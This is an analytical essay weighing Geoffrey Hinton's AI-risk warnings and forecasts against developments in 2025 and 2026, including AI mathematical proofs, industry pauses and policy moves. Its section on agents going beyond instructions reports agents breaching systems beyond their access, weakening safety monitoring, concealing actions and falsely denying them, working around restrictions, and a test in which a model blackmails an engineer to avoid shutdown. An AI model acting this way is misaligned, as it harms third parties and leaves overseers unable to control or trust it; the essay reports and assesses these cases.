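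Much of this dispute makes no difference to the danger. Krietzberg wrote that the takeover scenario assumes machines will become sentient, but Hinton's argument about control requires only a system that pursues goals effectively. A chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it understands chess. A lasting inability to deal with new situations would matter, because a system with that limit could not outmanoeuvre people for long. Critics who focused on this limit had a better argument than those who focused on the word "understand", and their argument could be tested on later models.

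### The supporters

The first statements of support mostly welcomed the prize as a larger platform for warnings that Hinton had already given. One was *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* (Aguirre, 2024). Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The institute congratulated the physics and chemistry laureates and noted that both Hinton and Hopfield continued to warn about AI. Many reports about Hinton omitted that Hopfield had signed the pause letter.

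In *Nobel Prizes and AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marc Rotenberg, who runs an AI policy think tank, compared Hinton to the Silicon Valley computer scientists who warned about AI in warfare in the 1980s. He placed Hinton with Bengio and Stuart Russell among researchers who both make breakthroughs and ask for accountability. He also noted that Hinton had endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI systems to have a way of stopping them. The state's governor vetoed it nine days before the prize announcement.

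Bengio's support for Hinton predates the prize. In May 2024 he, Hinton and other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that large companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Hinton did not give this figure in his October 2024 interviews. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, the two signed a letter with about 400 scientists in October 2026, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Bengio's support carries weight because he knows the technology as well as LeCun does. It is less useful as independent confirmation, since he and Hinton have worked closely for years and rely on much the same arguments.

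Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Nobel Prize in Physics* has comments from three researchers in Belfast and Dublin, none of whom mentioned Hinton's warnings. Deepak Padmanabhan explained how artificial neurons model relationships that do not follow a straight line, Rhodri Cusack described networks as models of how infants learn, and Peter Gallagher talked about finding bursts of radio waves from the sun. They were commenting on the science, so their silence about the warnings doesn't show whether they agreed with him.

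### How the 10% to 20% estimate arose

In late December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor and that day's guest editor, told him he was going up. Hinton replied, "If anything," and added that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

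The Guardian reported in its headline that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years, meaning he now thought it more likely. His words "If anything" give the headline a little support, but his direct answer to the question was "Not really", and the range was not new. He had given the same 10% to 20% in June 2024, in a question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said then that his own estimate was above 50% and that the lower range allowed for the opinions of other people he knew.

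He also did not claim to have calculated it. In August 2026 he told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). The following month he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed reasonable and 1% would be foolish, although nobody knew how to estimate it, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). These positions are in some tension, because if nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is hard to see why 1% should be foolish. The number is best read as his way of saying that the danger is large enough to act on but far from certain.

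### Huang's charge and the radiologists

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the estimate in September 2026 on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. He said it was "not grounded on science" and was not scientific just because it came from a scientist. Constantin reports that he went on to say, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Huang also thought such talk was harmful because it could frighten young people out of going to college.

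Huang was right that no body of data supports Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, as Hinton had conceded a month earlier. But Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang had himself forecast "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. That is a much bolder claim than Hinton's and no better supported. Huang also suggested that AI leaders had ulterior motives for their warnings, an awkward argument for him to make because his company sells chips to AI developers.

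Hinton answered in the Guardian in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". The comparison works well against the idea that only likely disasters matter, and it would still work at 1%. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a passenger can easily wait for the next bus, whereas giving up AI would mean giving up the medical advances that Hinton himself expects. He has also said that nobody will stop its development. Huang told Klein that laboratories that lack control of their AI should not release it, which is closer to Hinton's position than the rest of the interview suggests.

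The claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false. He spent decades predicting that neural networks would work while most of his field said they would not, and Nvidia owes much of its business to his being right. He also forecast that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years, and even the five years had not yet passed. Huang did have one serious example of a wrong prediction available.

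At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals adopted AI to measure organs, flag urgent scans and improve images, but they kept hiring radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

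Hinton's concession about timing is fair, but he also made the mistake of inferring what hospitals would do with their staff from what software could do with an image. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and answer for the diagnosis, and demand for scans grew. His later argument about jobs has the same weakness, although by June 2025 he was treating health care as an exception. The forecast also gives some support to Huang's complaint about harm, since a medical school that had followed Hinton's advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse.

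Hinton's failed forecast about one profession is a good reason to distrust his dates and his confidence, especially when he calls something obvious, but it does not show that people can control machines more intelligent than they are. He has also erred in the other direction, since until 2023 he thought such machines were much further away.

### How much authority the prize lends

The prize changed how people listened. Two days after the announcement, Fortune (2024) compared Hinton to Oppenheimer and Einstein. At the round table, Robinson said people now took what he said much more seriously, although he had always assumed nobody was listening.

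The prize is good evidence that Hinton understands how neural networks learn, so he is worth listening to on why engineers cannot simply program a network to obey, or why digital copies of a network can share what they learn. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict how fast hospitals will change, whether governments will cooperate, or how likely an unprecedented event is, because neither physicists nor anyone else has a special method for answering those questions.

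Credentials cannot settle the dispute, because both sides have them. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but reached the opposite conclusion about the danger. Hassabis and Baker won Nobel Prizes in the same year as Hinton. When such experts disagree, the sensible response is to examine their reasons and treat the disagreement as a sign that nobody should be very confident. One of the laureates in Stockholm, speaking about public distrust of science, said that scientists had to be clearer about what they are sure of and what they are not. Hinton is usually clear about his uncertainty when an interviewer asks him about the 10% to 20%, but people rarely repeat that caveat with the number.

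## The forecasts and warnings against the events of 2025 and 2026

The period Hinton forecast, five to 20 years from December 2024, runs from late 2029 to late 2044 and has not begun. But the events of 2025 and 2026 already bear on what he said in Stockholm, especially his claim that machines would exceed people in intellectual ability. Mathematics is a good place to check that claim because a computer can verify a proof step by step.

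### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He guessed that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than his guess allowed. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and adds that mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that was exciting in itself.

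OpenAI then announced proofs for harder problems. In September it said it had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. On 6 October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

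The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

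Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude. He published 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the code passed several independent checks, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

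After these results, Hinton's remark in the banquet speech that the new AI was better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning is out of date. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a proof that passes is reasoning in the strictest sense, whatever went on inside the network. It is no longer plausible that networks are good at guessing but poor at reasoning. Intuition may still be part of the explanation, because anyone searching for a long proof has to guess which of many possible steps is worth trying.

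Hinton had changed his emphasis well before these proofs. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about an Apple paper that found that AI models failed at logic puzzles once the puzzles became hard enough. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton replied that people also give up when a problem is far too hard for them, and that this shows they are not very good at reasoning, not that they can't reason. He expected the models to improve, and they did improve in mathematics.

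In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Riemann result is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. This fairly describes what mathematicians want from their work, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts Hinton, because a machine that reaches correct results nobody can follow is closer to what he fears than one that explains itself. People can also follow some AI proofs. In October AI proved a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the argument.

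The mathematician Kit Yates goes further than Hinton. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". But this is only one endeavour, and it suits machines unusually well because a program can check at once whether an answer is right, which is possible for few decisions in medicine, law or politics.

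### How close the forecasts now are

"I don't think AI is beyond human abilities yet in everything," Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*. He thought it could get there within "the next few to 20 years", then added "probably less". Taken literally, "20 years" moves the latest date in his forecast from 2044 to 2046, but "probably less" suggests that he no longer gave the latest date much weight. A month later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across many subjects, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

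Other forecasters' predictions vary more than Hinton's own statements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil defended much later dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

| Forecaster | What AI would do | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
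| Hinton, August 2026 | Be smarter than people at everything | A few to 20 years, "probably less" |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Exceed people at almost all intellectual tasks | Plausible within a decade |
| AI Futures Project | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | Become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate work fully | Median of 2040 |

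The AI Futures Project gives a large chance that AI will surpass human intellect before Hinton's forecast window opens, which he called "just possible" in 2024. Erdil's median falls well inside the window. Hinton's forecast is loose enough that neither outcome would refute it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton thinks AI is close to building its successors without human help. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

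### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2024 Hinton had to argue about loss of control mostly from analogies, but by 2026 he could point to cases. In July of that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task had been to work out how to exploit a software flaw. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton says the agents learned to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed further intrusions, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

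OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Later that month OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. The company suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

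Anthropic reported similar trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases support the first half of Hinton's argument about control, that an agent may adopt subgoals nobody gave it because they help with its task. An agent that switches off monitoring to finish a job has adopted such a subgoal, and it can do so without hating people or having a general wish to rule.

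Much less evidence supports the second half, in which agents gather power that outlasts the task and keep it when people try to take it back. Both companies could still investigate and restrict their systems. Hinton's 2025 example of a language model that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off most likely came from a test Anthropic built around a fictional company. The test shows what a model may do in a situation designed to elicit blackmail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In October 2026, Hinton told the Guardian that people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He was right about the agents, but the takeover has not happened.

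The delays in discovering these incidents are more troubling than the damage. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach in September, three months after it happened. Police in Philadelphia found out only after two months that Claude had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Staying in control of AI systems depends on noticing problems quickly, and nobody considers the systems involved here more intelligent than people in general.

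In September Hinton gave a more careful account of the danger than the usual one, in which a machine follows orders too literally. If someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said, a moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the person wanted a better world for people to live in. More intelligence could therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being, but at present its main concern is whatever goal it has. This concession weakens the simple claim that danger grows with intelligence and shifts the question to what developers can make an AI care about.

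### Six weeks against a race

Hinton said at the Nobel banquet that companies motivated by short-term profits would not put safety first. On 30 November 2026, two of the leading companies made announcements that count against this claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

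The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure indicates a better model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

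The delay puts a company in a race at a real disadvantage, and Hinton's blanket statement about profit-driven firms does not account for it. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI's limits are only a proposal, and two days after making it, the company opened its personal agents, which can send email and make purchases, to a much larger group of subscribers. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and, according to Kennedy, had committed $1 trillion to infrastructure without yet making a net profit. A company with such commitments will find it hard to wait much longer than six weeks.

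Ten days before the announcements, Channel 4 News reported that Hinton was glad Anthropic warned of the dangers but was not convinced by its argument for carrying on regardless, that China might otherwise get there first. In September, he had thought the companies' calls to slow down were only better than nothing. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models, because a company that sets its own pause can also end it.

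### The short-term risks since the speech

Criminals' use of AI has grown well beyond the phishing that Hinton mentioned. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws doubled too.

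The evidence on biological weapons gives his critics more support. In 2024 Hinton said that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design a virus like Covid. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, and help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed them. Designing a virus is a different skill from handling one, but a lone attacker would need both. The trial used models from mid-2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic was treating its newer Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against Hinton's timing than against the danger itself.

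Hinton had predicted that autonomous weapons would not be regulated, and so far he has been nearly right. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement is more than Hinton had expected, but neither side has anything to inspect because it is unwritten.

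Surveillance is hard to measure because governments rarely publish figures on it. OpenAI disclosed one case in February 2025, when it banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media posts in Western countries. OpenAI believed the tool served Chinese security agencies.

The claim about echo chambers concerns feeds that keep people indignant. The nearest recent experiment tested a chatbot instead. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had it argue covertly against its users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), they report a shift equivalent to one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Slow, hidden influence may be weaker than many people assume, but a chatbot arguing about one policy is different from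 a feed full of outrage, and the 21-point shift is hardly comforting.

Hinton's most hopeful prediction, that AI assistants would raise productivity in almost all industries, has little support yet. The economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains in the US as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). The evidence on whether AI has reduced young people's employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

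At the Las Vegas conference, Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain, told Hinton's audience that companies were giving marketing coordinators broader work rather than dismissing them. Like the story about Hinton's niece, this is only an anecdote. The economist Anton Korinek, speaking later, gave a reason to worry that does not depend on mass unemployment. If machines can reproduce labour, he said, wages will probably make up a smaller share of the economy even as it grows faster.

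### How Hinton's message changed

In July 2025 Hinton agreed with Thompson that the chance of a catastrophe for humanity within 20 years was about 20%. This was the top of his earlier range, though he called such numbers "gut feelings". He compared AI to a cute tiger cub whose owner ought to worry about what happens when it grows up. His proposed remedy had changed, and he now wanted international institutes to work on making AI benevolent, separately from efforts to make it more intelligent.

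That August he began to describe the goal as something like a mother's instinct. In Stockholm the example of a baby controlling its mother had not reassured him, but he now presented it as the plan. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 he again compared people to a dependent child, and told the Telegraph that unless developers make AI care about us, "we're toast". *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also raised the main difficulty himself, which is that a system that can rewrite its own code might remove the concern for people that its makers put there. Babies can rely on a mother's instincts partly because she cannot easily change them.

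Hinton took stronger political positions in the same period. On the day of the prize, he said nobody would ever stop the development of AI. A year later, he and more than 1,500 others signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In November 2025, he appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University to warn about unemployment and the lack of regulation.

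Sanders then brought Hinton to Congress. On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private briefing for senators of both parties, with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as announced beforehand (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He said the argument that resonated with senators was a comparison with how the government checks that medicines are safe. A week later Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By the end of the month, talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

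Hinton's demands are not fully consistent. In September he said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But a ban on superintelligence is a brake, and their November conversation convinced Kennedy that Hinton wanted to slow everything down. Hinton could reply that he would steer ordinary AI and stop only the kind that nobody knows how to control, but he has not said where the boundary between them lies. The scientists' letter that he signed in October is easier to act on. It calls for containment standards for models that can hack and for an international body to record containment failures. Such a body would shorten delays like the one Australia experienced.

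By October he was speaking of less time. He told the Guardian, in the interview that Constantin describes, that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" and that after a takeover "you don't get a second chance". In a second interview, covered in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*, he said it might take a serious catastrophe before governments regulated AI, and feared that the gap between rich and poor could tear society apart. He also wondered whether humanity would have been better off without the technology, though only weeks earlier, in Tenerife, he had argued that its benefits were too great to abandon it. In October 2024 he had said that he would make the same choices again in the same circumstances. That is compatible with his later doubt, because he was talking about what he knew when he made those choices, not what he fears now, but he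 had sounded less doubtful when he won the prize.
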